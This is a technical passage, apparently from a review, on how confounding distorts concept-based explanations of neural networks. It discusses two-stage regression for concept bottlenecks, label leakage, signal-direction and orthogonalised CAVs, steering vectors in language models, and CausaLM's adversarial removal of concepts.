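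The difference comes from the number of dimensions. Each input of 100 numbers mixes 100 concept values with 100 context values, and no formula can recover 200 unknowns from 100 measurements. In the orthogonal case, the labels affect 50 dimensions and the contexts affect the other 50, so a network with enough data can learn to ignore the context dimensions.

The data were favourable in other ways. The labels and contexts were independent by construction. Among examples with the same label, the concepts had a standard deviation of only 0.02 in the main experiment and 0.1 in a noisier one, compared with about 1 for the variation that came from the labels. The inputs also did not include the label's direct influence, which appears in the graph, so the tests did not cover the case in the last row of the table.

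### Tests on bird photographs

On the CUB photographs, Bahadori and Heckerman trained a regular bottleneck on the individual annotation scores and a corrected one on the species averages.

| Measure | Regular | Two-stage regression |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with species averages, all concepts | 0.406 | 0.508 |
| The same, for the ten colour concepts that looked most confounded | 0.283 | 0.389 |
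| Correct species among the five best guesses | 39.5% | 49.3% |

The rank correlations compare the concept values predicted from the photographs with the species averages. The corrected model was trained to predict these averages, whereas the regular model was trained on individual annotations. The corrected model should therefore score higher even if the averages were wrong, so the increase is weak evidence that the new concepts describe the birds more accurately.

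Individual photographs provide more direct evidence. For the back and upper tail of the cormorant in greenish light, the corrected model predicted "green" values of 0.11 and 0.16 instead of the annotator's 1. For the back of an Ivory Gull, it predicted 0.08 instead of 0.5. These values are plausible and illustrate how the correction can help. But the researchers picked these photographs from a set of twelve in which the correction made a large difference, so the examples don't show how often it helps.

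The higher species accuracy is a real improvement in prediction, but it does not necessarily mean that the concepts are better, because the species averages also give the network extra information about the species.

### The ranking and the remove-and-retrain test

The method ranks the concepts for each photograph by how far their predicted values exceed the dataset average, without using the label predictor g. The ranking therefore shows which concepts are distinctive for a bird, and these may not be the ones the model uses. "Green back" could rank first for an unusually green bird even if g gave it a weight of zero, and a concept whose absence identifies a species would rank near the bottom even if g relied on it.

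Bahadori and Heckerman tested the ranking with remove-and-retrain, a benchmark for interpretability methods that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. They set the lowest-ranked concepts to zero, retrained g on the rest, and recorded how often the correct species was among the five best guesses. They did this for 10% to 95% of the concepts and averaged three runs. If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall slowly, because the least useful concepts are removed first.

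The corrected model's accuracy fell more slowly, even after the researchers divided each curve by its starting value to adjust for that model's higher starting accuracy. With 95% of the concepts masked, leaving about 16 of 312, both models still predicted species reasonably well. Masking a small share of the concepts even improved accuracy, probably because it removed noise.

These curves measure how well the remaining values can predict the species after retraining, so they do not show what the original g relied on. The mask itself can also help prediction. Since the scores are computed for each photograph, different photographs keep different concepts, and the positions of the zeros carry information. A list of a bird's 16 most distinctive concepts could help a lot in identifying it, even without their values. The corrected model has an advantage here because its concepts vary mainly with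 the species. A fairer comparison would apply both rankings to the same concept values and also train one predictor on the masks alone.

### What class averages leave out

After the first step, every photograph of a species has the same target. If half the birds of a species are males with red breasts and half are females with brown ones, the target for "red breast" is 0.5 for all of them. The average is correct for the species but wrong for every individual. With enough data and a squared error, a network trained on such targets approaches

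d̂(x) = Σₖ P(y = k | x) · c̄ₖ

where c̄ₖ is the average annotation in class k. In other words, the concept predictor estimates how probable each species is and then looks up the species averages. It has no need to examine the breast if the bill identifies the species.

The direct arrow from label to input allows for this kind of feature. In standard two-stage regression, that arrow would disqualify the label as an instrument, because an instrument may influence the outcome only through the variable under study. Bahadori and Heckerman acknowledge that the label reaches the input by two paths, and they give priority to the path through the concepts so that it carries as much predictive information as possible. Their method can therefore attribute features to the concepts that are unrelated to them.

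The number of classes sets another limit, which is most severe when there are only two. If y is 0 or 1, the class average of any concept j has the form aⱼ + bⱼy, and the best prediction from the input is

d̂ⱼ(x) = aⱼ + bⱼ · P(y = 1 | x)

Each concept is then a rescaled copy of the predicted probability of the class. In a melanoma classifier, "irregular streaks" and "ruler" would rise and fall together, and no analysis of the corrected values could separate them. More generally, the averages over K classes can vary in at most K − 1 independent ways. With four severity grades, the ten clinical concepts for the knee x-rays can vary in at most three independent ways, and with 200 species, the 312 bird concepts can vary in at most 199.

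### Label leakage

Class averages can also cause leakage, which earlier appeared as a side effect of joint training. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage for a concept i as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reveals about the other. The predicted concept Ĉᵢ leaks if it reveals more about the label Y than the true concept Cᵢ does. A yes/no concept can provide at most 1 bit about the label. But if eight equally common species have eight different averages, the average identifies the species and provides 3 bits.

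Leakage matters because people act on concept values. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode this in the grade's value. A clinician who corrects the grade then also changes the information about spread.

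Training the concept predictor separately does not always prevent leakage, because the format of its predictions can also cause it. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of four clusters of points whose concept was easy to recognise but useless for predicting the label. The label predictor was right 49.5% of the time when it received yes/no concept values, no better than guessing, but 85.6% of the time when it received probabilities. Accuracy rose because a probability also reflects how far a point lies from the concept boundary, and on each side of the boundary the two labels lay at different distances.

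Yes/no values prevent this leakage but discard legitimate uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues therefore switched off random parts of the network during prediction and averaged the yes/no answers over many runs. Label accuracy with the useless concept stayed at 49.7%. On another dataset, where uncertainty about the concept helped to predict the label, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 95.2%. Averaging probabilities instead of yes/no answers brought the leakage back. Bahadori and Heckerman's random draws are also continuous values, so they represent uncertainty but probably don't prevent leakage.

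Class averages add a more direct route for leakage, because the label determines the training targets. Whether a leakage measure detects this depends on its reference values. Parisini and colleagues' score for leakage between concepts and task compares the information about the label in the predicted concepts with that in the annotated concepts. It could detect the information added by averaging if the original annotations are the reference, but would count most of it as part of the true concept if the class averages are. The same applies to the measure in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), which checks whether concepts with little true relation to the label still predict it.

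Low leakage scores also need checking. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four bottleneck designs on synthetic benchmarks, and the design with almost no measured leakage predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### When the context depends on the class

The correction removes only those influences of the context that are the same, on average, in every class. Suppose two equally common species, A and B, both have brown backs, but annotators wrongly mark "green back" in half of all photographs taken among leaves. Species A is among leaves in 80% of its photographs and species B in 20%. The class averages are

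```
A: 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40
B: 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10
```

The regular concept predictor responds to leaves, giving any bird among leaves a value of 0.5 and any other bird 0. If the corrected predictor can tell the species apart, it gives every bird of species A a value of 0.40, even against the sky, and every bird of species B a value of 0.10. The error then depends on the species instead of the photograph's background.

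The corrected concept still improves prediction. A label predictor given only the regular concept can output "A" for birds among leaves and "B" for the others, which is right 80% of the time. With the corrected concept, it can be right every time, even though neither species is green. The higher species accuracy in the bird experiments could therefore occur even if the correction failed to remove the confounding.

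The error also makes the bottleneck harder to correct by hand. A user might see that a bird of species A isn't green and change its value from 0.40 to 0. That moves it closer to the typical value for species B, so the label predictor would probably switch from the right species to the wrong one.

Rounding the averages to 0 or 1 would fix this example, since both are below 0.5. This is equivalent to the majority vote that Koh and colleagues used to clean the same dataset. But if annotators made the mistake in 70% of the photographs taken among leaves, the averages would be 0.56 and 0.14, and the vote would label every bird of species A as green.

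The coding of the bird annotations can create the same problem even when the annotators make no mistakes. A part that is not visible counts as 0.5. If a species never has a green back but its back is hidden in 40% of its photographs, its average for "green back" is 0.20. Another species without a green back that is usually photographed in full view would have an average near 0. Posture and habitat, which differ among species, influence how often a part is hidden.

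If someone has recorded the context, the averages can account for it. In the example, photographs without leaves correctly give an average of 0 for both species. This requires some photographs of each species in the other setting, and it gives up the advantage that the confounder can remain unobserved. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) suggests an easier way to get these records. An expert marks concepts such as "beach" or "grass" as unwanted for recognising birds, and the trained model's scores for those concepts then serve as context labels. Those scores can also be confounded, since a detector for "beach" may respond partly to gulls.

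Independence can also fail when the same person labels both the concepts and the class. If a radiologist reads both the bone spurs and the severity grade from one blurred x-ray, the blur may affect both judgements. The grade would then share a cause with the errors in the concept, so it would not be a valid instrument.

### Applying the correction to TCAV

Bahadori and Heckerman propose using the same first step for TCAV, replacing the annotations with the debiased concepts, but they report no experiment with it. The extension would be valuable because it would allow the correction to be used with existing classifiers.

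This method has two problems. First, users often collect concept examples from other sources, such as a search engine, and pictures of striped fabric have no label among the classes of an animal classifier. Second, the method is circular. If the concept values depend only on the class, the CAV points from classes with a low average concept value to classes with a high one. In the example with the leaves, the CAV for "green back" would point from species B to species A. A step in that direction would raise the classifier's score for species A almost by definition, so "green back" would receive a high TCAV score even if the classifier ignored colour.

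### Bottlenecks with causal graphs

No replication of the bird experiments appears to have been published. Yeh and colleagues restate the equations in their review and add that debiased concepts may never contain everything needed to predict the label, because the input may hold other predictive information, including spurious correlations. Bahadori and Heckerman propose measuring this gap by training an unrestricted network on what the bottleneck fails to predict.

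Later work has applied causal graphs to a different part of the bottleneck. An ordinary bottleneck connects every concept directly to the label, so "cough" and "smoker" can both appear as reasons for lung cancer, as if suppressing a cough would lower the risk. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, arrange the concepts and the label in a causal graph instead. The model computes each variable from its direct causes, or parents:

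Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ(x) Vⱼ   (sum over the parents j of variable i)

A separate network computes the weights θᵢⱼ, which can differ from input to input. To find the graph, an algorithm searches for arrows consistent with the data. For each uncertain arrow, a language model with access to background documents gives ten answers, and the most frequent one is used.

De Felice and colleagues tested the model on coloured digits, which it had to classify as odd or even. All odd digits were green in training, and the colours were reversed in the test. The data suggested an arrow between colour and the label, which the language model removed. All the models still failed on the test images because the network that reads the image had learned the correlation. When the researchers supplied the correct digit, their model's accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement among the models. The graph therefore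 corrected the step from concepts to the label but not the step from the image to the concepts, which is where Bahadori and Heckerman's confounder acts. De Felice and colleagues leave hidden confounders to future work.

In another experiment they measured the causal concept effect of "attractive" on "should be hired" in CelebA, using hiring labels they had constructed. All the influence ran through a third variable, "qualified". When they fixed the value of "qualified", the effect was exactly 0 in their model, but it rose from 12.3% to 21.9% in a standard bottleneck with a linear label predictor. The zero follows from the design, because fixing the only variable on a path blocks the path. It also describes a change to a concept inside the model, not to the photograph.

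The approach depends on the graph, and the procedure still got 22 arrows wrong in a weather-forecasting benchmark with 66 true arrows. Information can also bypass the concepts through the input-dependent weights. After the researchers removed some concepts from a small medical dataset, a linear bottleneck's accuracy dropped to 56.0%, while their model kept 70.8%, about the same as a network with no bottleneck. They count this as an advantage, but information that reaches the label without appearing in any concept is also missing from the explanation.

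### Noisy concept labels

Other work deals with errors in concept labels that are unrelated to the context. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each yes/no concept label with a fixed probability. On the bird photographs, flipping 40% of the labels reduced species accuracy from 74.3% to 4.0%, although the accuracy of the predicted concepts fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and these accounted for most of the loss in species accuracy.

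Park and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to train with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights at which small changes barely increase the error. With 20% of the labels flipped, this raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. The second is to have a person correct the concepts about which the trained model is least certain. At the same noise level, correcting five of these per photograph raised the ordinary model's accuracy to 71.2%, compared with 56.2% for five random concepts.

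Class averages handle random flips better than other kinds of error. If the clean labels are the same for all birds of a species, as they are after the majority vote by Koh and colleagues, a new vote over about 30 training photographs per species would reduce a 40% error rate to about 14%, and a 20% error rate to well under 0.1%. Two-stage regression may therefore owe part of its improvement on the birds to removing ordinary annotation noise, which requires no causal graph. The published comparison doesn't separate this effect from the correction for confounding.

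*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective instead of the labels. At each step, the model samples concept values from its own predictions, and the objective favors the annotated value over the sampled one without assuming the annotation is correct. When the two values agree, the concept contributes no update.

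Penaloza and colleagues also tested noise that depended on the annotators' confidence, flipping 10% of labels at the highest confidence level and 40% at the lowest. With this noise, their objective raised the accuracy of a standard bottleneck on the birds from 73.3% to 79.3%. Without added noise, it raised accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%, so much of the gain does not depend on it.

Their noise is more realistic than uniform flips because annotators are often unsure about parts that are hard to see. But the flips still go in either direction, whereas greenish light makes annotators err consistently towards "green". A network can learn this pattern from the photographs. Once its own draws are also "green" in that light, they match the mistaken annotations, and the objective does not correct them.

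## Balanced samples, signal directions and orthogonality constraints

Two-stage regression replaces the concept labels, while other corrections keep the labels and change how the concept direction is estimated from them. The most direct of these corrections require a record of the confounder for every example.

### When the confounder is recorded

In the earlier example with two activations, s carries the concept c and t carries the confounder u. Subtracting the averages gives a direction that tilts 38.7 degrees from the s-axis towards t. A set of 1,000 such inputs would contain these combinations:

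| | Confounder present | Confounder absent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 450 | 50 |
| Concept absent | 50 | 450 |

To balance the sample, an analyst keeps 50 inputs from each cell. The confounder is then as common with the concept as without it, so the two averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), and the tilt is 0 degrees.

Stratifying means comparing only inputs with the same confounder value. Where the confounder is present, the averages are (1, 1) with the concept and (−1, 1) without it. Where it is absent, they are (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The difference is (2, 0) in both strata, so the average difference is also (2, 0).

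One can also regress the activations a on the concept and the confounder together:

a = β₀ + β_c · c + β_u · u + error

The coefficient β_c is the change in the activations that accompanies the concept when the confounder stays the same. Here β_c = (1, 0), again without tilt, and β_u = (0, 1) gives an untilted direction for the confounder. The regression assumes that the two contributions add up. If stripes changed the activations differently in bright and dark photographs, the stratified differences would show this, whereas the regression would average over it.

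Balancing discards 800 of the 1,000 inputs. Regression uses them all, but they are less informative when concept and confounder are correlated. With a correlation of ρ, n inputs give an estimate of β_c about as precise as n(1 − ρ²) balanced inputs would, which is 360 in the example. At a correlation of 1, the positivity requirement is violated, this number is zero, and no estimate exists.

All three estimates also depend on accurate records of the confounder. If a random 10% of the confounder labels in the example are wrong, both stratification and joint regression give a direction of (1, 0.49), which tilts 26 degrees, two thirds of the original tilt.

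### Sampling within one class

Often the class is the only thing recorded about the context. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend taking all the examples for a CAV from a single class. They compare methods for correcting classifiers that rely on shortcuts, so they want a direction for the shortcut. In one of their datasets, the classifier has to recognise smiling faces, and a watermark is usually bolder on the smiling ones. A watermark CAV computed from the whole dataset would point partly towards smiles. If all the photographs show smiling people, a smile no longer distinguishes those with a bold watermark from the rest.

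This is stratification with one stratum. It removes confounders that are constant within the class, but not those that vary. It also needs a class in which some examples have the concept and others don't. After the majority vote on the bird annotations, no species meets this condition.

Restricting the sample can also create a correlation. Suppose c and u are independent, and a class such as "refer to a specialist" consists of the patients with at least one of the two. Within that class, patients without c always have u, while only half of those with c have it. The difference between the two groups' averages is (2, −1), which tilts 26.6 degrees away from the confounder, although the whole dataset would give no tilt. Sampling within a class is therefore safest when the class influences the concept and the confounder, and risky when they determine the class.

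When nobody has labelled the shortcut, Delzer and Bender get labels from spectral relevance analysis, which groups images by the regions the classifier relied on. They found that the method works poorly on complex features and very small groups. Because a 10% error rate restores so much tilt, these labels need checking before anyone uses them to adjust a direction.

### Weight vectors and signal directions

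Even with balanced examples, a linear classifier's weights may not point in the direction of the concept. The weights are chosen to separate two groups, and an activation can help with that without responding to the concept. A brain-imaging paper, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives a simple example. One measurement equals the target minus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. Their sum is the best prediction, so both get a weight of 1, although the second measurement is unrelated to the target.

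Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014, also for brain recordings. They distinguished the weight vector, or filter, from the pattern, which describes how the measurements change with the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives their conversion from one to the other for a linear model with weights w:

pattern = Cov(x, x) · w

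Cov(x, x) is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and the product is the covariance of each input with the model's output. In the brain-imaging case, the covariance between the pure noise and the output is zero, as it should be.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) explains that if the data contain a signal and a distractor, the weight vector has to be perpendicular to the distractor to cancel it, so the distractor largely determines the vector's direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that the weight vector and the signal point in the same direction only if the activations vary equally in every direction.

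Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply the idea to concepts. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the label t from the activations. Their Pattern-CAV comes from predicting the activations from the label, which gives

h = Cov(a, t) / Var(t)

Suppose a concept is labelled 1 when present and 0 when absent, a share p of the examples has it, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without it. Then Cov(a, t) = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋) and Var(t) = p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the Pattern-CAV, which is μ₊ − μ₋.

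This difference is the direction that tilted 38.7 degrees, while a least-squares classifier on the same data tilted only 18 degrees. Whether the signal direction is an improvement depends on what is wrong with the data. Suppose that the brightness of each photograph adds the same random amount, with variance 1, to both activations. The table shows the tilt of each direction, where negative values mean a tilt away from the confounder.

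| Data | Weight vector | Signal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and confounder correlated | 18° | 38.7° |
| Uncorrelated, shared brightness noise | −24° | 0° |
| Correlated, shared brightness noise | 0° | 38.7° |

In the second row, the classifier subtracts some of t from s to cancel the brightness, which turns its weight vector away from the concept. Brightness averages out of the signal direction because it is the same, on average, with and without the concept, but the confounder remains because it differs between the two groups. The weight vector's angle is 0 degrees in the last row only because the two errors happen to be equal and opposite.

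### Tests of Pattern-CAVs

Testing a concept direction requires knowing the true direction. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, obtained it by adding an artefact, such as a timestamp or extra brightness, to an image and recording how the activations changed. They measured the cosine similarity between each CAV and the average change, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. In a VGG-16 image network, the signal direction scored above 0.9 on all three datasets, while CAVs from four kinds of linear model scored below 0.6. Heatmaps showing where each CAV responds looked equally convincing on these datasets, so a convincing heatmap is poor evidence that the direction is correct.

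Pahde and colleagues found the same advantage at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. As expected, the weight vectors were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

They also examined the effect on TCAV. In a simulation with two activations, the classifier ignored the concept, so the correct score was 0.5. The Pattern-CAV gave a sensitivity of zero for every noise direction, while the sensitivity along the weight vector changed with the direction of the noise. For trained networks, they used FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird pictures, and defined each of ten classes by a single body part. All other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, Pattern-CAVs gave TCAV scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the weight vectors gave scores closer to 0.5. In ResNet18, all the methods reached the maximum distance.

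Their largest experiment used the directions to correct classifiers. They trained networks on x-rays of children's hands in which extra brightness accompanied one age group, and on skin photographs in which a timestamp accompanied melanoma. They then trained the networks further with a penalty on the squared directional derivative along the artefact's CAV, so that the output would stop depending on the artefact. The table gives accuracy on test images that all contained the artefact. For the weight vectors, it gives the result from the best of the four kinds of linear model.

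| Network and artefact | No correction | Best weight vector | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50, brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer, brightness | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
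| Vision transformer, timestamp | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The improvement is large only for VGG-16 with the timestamp, and modest or absent elsewhere. For real sticking plasters in skin photographs, the choice of CAV barely affected accuracy, partly because some of the networks hardly relied on the plasters to begin with.

None of these tests involved much confounding of the concept by other image content. The researchers decided which images received an artefact and chose the other bird parts at random. The results show that signal directions resist noise, but they provide no evidence about concepts that naturally occur together. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

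A correlated property can distort a difference of averages. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests this with steering vectors, which are directions added to a language model's activations to change its output. The vectors for ten concepts were computed from average activations. When the example texts covered topics in their natural proportions, the vectors scored 0.565 on a steering benchmark. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the score dropped to 0.306, and the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of that topic. Removing the topic direction from the vectors raised the score to 0.583.

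### Making concept directions orthogonal

Removing a known confounder's direction from a CAV looks like a general remedy. It works if the confounder's direction is itself clean, but an estimate from the same data usually isn't. In the example with two activations, the inputs with and without the confounder have average activations that differ by (1.6, 2). This direction tilts 38.7 degrees towards the concept, just as the concept's direction tilts towards the confounder. Subtracting the part of the concept direction that lies along it gives

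(2, 1.6) − (6.4 / 6.56) × (1.6, 2) = (0.44, −0.35)

The result tilts −38.7 degrees, so the correction overshoots by the original error. For the classifier that responds only to t, the concept's TCAV score changes from 1.0 to 0, which is equally wrong because the concept has no effect. The new direction is also only 22% as long as the original, so sampling errors in the averages affect it more.

The overshoot occurs because only one of the two directions moves. The estimated directions are at 38.7 and 51.3 degrees from the s-axis. Turning them apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular puts them at 0 and 90 degrees, the correct angles.

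*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* uses a loss that adjusts all the directions together. If C is a matrix with one CAV per row, each of length 1, then CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The loss penalises its distance from the identity matrix I, in which the similarity of different concepts is zero:

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the squared error of the Pattern-CAVs, and α sets the weight of the orthogonality penalty. A variation multiplies the penalty for chosen pairs by a factor β, so that training concentrates on the most entangled concepts. In principle, the loss moves both directions equally only if the two concepts are equally common. The squared error resists changes to each CAV in proportion to the variance of its label. A concept present in 5% of the images has less than a fifth of the label variance of one present in half, so the rarer concept's direction turns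 further.

The tests used VGG16 and ResNet18 networks on two datasets, CelebA and FunnyBirds. CelebA has labels for 40 facial attributes. The FunnyBirds data had 50 classes, and 70% of the birds with a given type of beak had the same type of tail. After 300 rounds of training on the new loss, the CAVs were nearly or completely orthogonal in every case. Their area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures how well they separate images with and without the concept, decreased slightly on average. It increased most for "pale skin" and decreased most for "young". In a further test on CelebA, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 produced fully orthogonal CAVs with a good AUROC, while much larger values produced directions that were orthogonal but no longer represented the concepts.

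These tests use AUROC as a proxy for whether a direction is correct, but it measures this only partly. In the example with two activations, the direction that overshoots to −38.7 degrees has an AUROC of 0.73, which is low enough to reveal the error. But the direction with an 18-degree tilt has an AUROC of 0.999, slightly higher than the correct direction's 0.998. A confounder that usually accompanies the concept helps detect the concept, so a high AUROC cannot rule out a moderate tilt.

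Applications provide stronger evidence. One test added the "necktie" direction to the internal code of an image generator and turned the result back into a picture. The ordinary CAV gave people moustaches and glasses as well as a necktie, while the orthogonal CAV added the necktie with fewer other changes. This is evidence that the orthogonal CAV captures the necktie concept more cleanly, although the pictures were selected examples.

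Another test involved removing a shortcut. A timestamp appeared in 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so a network could use it to recognise blond hair. A white box appeared in half of the photographs with a timestamp and in 10% of those without. The correction subtracted activations along the timestamp's CAV at each prediction. With the ordinary CAV, accuracy improved slightly on photographs that all had a timestamp, but dropped considerably on clean ones. With the orthogonal CAV, the network did well on both. The ordinary CAV probably pointed partly towards blond hair, so subtracting it removed information that the network needed. Estimating the timestamp's direction from photographs of blond people alone should also have prevented this loss.

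### When the true directions are not orthogonal

The constraint works in the running example because the network stores the concept and the confounder along perpendicular axes, but a network doesn't have to do this. Beards and moustaches are both facial hair, and smiling raises the cheeks, so the representations in each pair may share features even when the data are perfectly balanced.

Suppose the true directions of the concept and the confounder are 60 degrees apart, with the concept at 0 degrees. The table compares the estimated concept direction with and without the orthogonality constraint, assuming the constraint turns both directions by the same amount.

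| Correlation between concept and confounder | Difference of averages | After symmetric orthogonalisation | Joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | −15° | 0° |
| 0.8 | 26° | −15° | 0° |

The constraint reduces the error from 26 to 15 degrees when the data are correlated, but introduces an error of 15 degrees when they are uncorrelated and the plain estimate is already correct. Collecting more examples would not remove this 15-degree error, because it comes from the assumption about the network. Delzer and Bender similarly point out that removing a shortcut's direction from every input preserves accuracy on clean inputs only if the useful features are roughly perpendicular to the shortcut, which is doubtful for small datasets and entangled representations.

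Joint regression assumes nothing about angles. It requires labels for both concepts on the same images, but so does the orthogonality loss in the CelebA experiments. Those experiments compare the new CAVs only with CAVs estimated separately. A comparison with a regression on all 40 attributes would show whether the constraint adds anything beyond the labels. The constraint could still help when two concepts almost always coincide and the regression becomes unstable.

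Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, builds a similar constraint into the network. During training, a special layer decorrelates the activations and represents each concept on its own axis. This avoids a search for directions afterwards but changes the network, so it does not explain an existing one. Because the layer's axes are uncorrelated, they also cannot perfectly reproduce concepts that are correlated in the data. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.8 and the layer treats them equally, each axis can have a correlation of at most 0.89 with its own concept, and at that maximum its correlation with the other concept is 0.45.

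### Steering vectors that absorb the output label

In language models, a vector meant to represent a skill can represent a preferred answer instead. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. A small Llama model answered "entailment" every time. It correctly judged that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it missed all 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice".

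Yuan and Vlachos computed a steering vector from the difference between the average activations in successful and failed cases. When they added it only to the types of problem the model got wrong, accuracy rose to 100%, which looked as if the vector had repaired the model's reasoning. When they added the same vector to problems the model already solved, accuracy dropped from 99.6% to 40.4%, because 298 of 500 correct answers became "contradiction".

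Success and failure had coincided almost perfectly with particular labels, so the vector had captured the choice of label. Further tests support this explanation. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the desired label's score produced the same accuracy as adding the steering vector. Adding the vector only at the final answer reproduced the full improvement, while adding it only during the written reasoning had no effect. A vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, reduced accuracy on the solved problems to 44.2%, so the problem is not limited to vectors computed by subtracting averages.

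They suggest the same remedies as for other confounded directions, such as balancing the successes and failures by class or removing the directions of the output labels. Balancing runs into the positivity problem here, since this model never answered "contradiction" correctly. Their test is easier to apply. It resembles a check for collateral damage, but uses problems with the same answer labels, because unrelated tasks such as trivia would not reveal a bias towards "contradiction".

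### Directions for reading and for changing a concept

The difference between weight vectors and signal directions also determines what each is good for. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses in language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They constructed a continuous range of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within the two groups. As with the penalty for an ordinary CAV, a small λ gives a direction suited to classification, and a very large one gives the difference between the averages.

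For each direction, they measured how well it detected a concept (the truthfulness of an answer or the sentiment of a review) and how strongly it changed the model's behaviour. Pushing harder along any direction has a larger effect, so they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance of an activation within the groups, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference between the group averages. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times as large. For truthfulness, the best direction for detection had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference between the group averages. Repeating the comparison at other layers gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations.

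The results for sentiment were less clear. The best direction for detection already steered about as well as the difference between the averages, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better on new data. Most of this advantage seems to have come from using different kinds of text for detection and steering. When the texts matched, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

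TCAV measures how a model's output responds to a step along a direction, so it resembles steering more than detection. Users who choose a CAV by its classification accuracy may therefore choose the wrong one for TCAV. But a strong steering effect does not prove that a direction is unconfounded, because a step along a confounded direction can raise the output of a classifier that ignores the concept.

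## Adversarial training of the representation

Adversarial removal changes the representation, which concept-direction methods leave fixed, until a second network can no longer predict the concept from it. The resulting change in the classifier's output is an estimate of the concept's effect.

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach for text, where counterfactuals are hard to write. Its example is a classifier that labels news articles as positive or negative. The classifier may rely on adjectives, but writers choose their adjectives partly according to the politician they are describing. Deleting the adjectives is easy, but rewriting the article to be about a different politician is much harder, because the politician also influences the topics and the other people in it. *CausaLM* therefore leaves the article unchanged and computes a representation of it that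 lacks the concept.

### Treated and control concepts

The analyst starts by drawing a causal graph of the concepts that produce the text. The treated concept is the one whose effect the analyst wants to know. Control concepts are correlated with it, and the representation should keep them. In the news example, adjectives are the treated concept and the politician is the control:

```
politician → adjectives → article → representation → classifier output
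politician → article
```

A consequence of the treated concept makes a poor control. For example, a patient's depression may lead a doctor to recommend a treatment, and the clinical note then records the recommendation. Feder and colleagues point out that no representation could keep everything about the recommendation while losing the depression behind it. Without controlling for the recommendation, the estimate includes depression's influence through it.

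### The loss and gradient reversal

The method starts from BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. BERT's original training consists of filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another. Feder and colleagues continue this training and add one task for each treated or control concept. Every task has its own small classifier, called a head, on top of the shared network, the encoder. For n training examples, the loss is

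L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ L_MLM + L_NSP + L_CC − λ L_TC ]

L_MLM is the error on the masked words, L_NSP the error on the sentence pairs, L_CC the error in predicting the control concept, and L_TC the error in predicting the treated concept. Each additional control concept adds a positive term. The weight λ, unrelated to the λ of earlier sections, sets the strength of the forgetting.

To remove information about adjectives from the representation, the method masks all the adjectives in a text and an equal number of other words, and the treated-concept head predicts which masked words were adjectives. The control head labels the part of speech of every word that is not an adjective, so that the encoder keeps the rest of the grammatical information.

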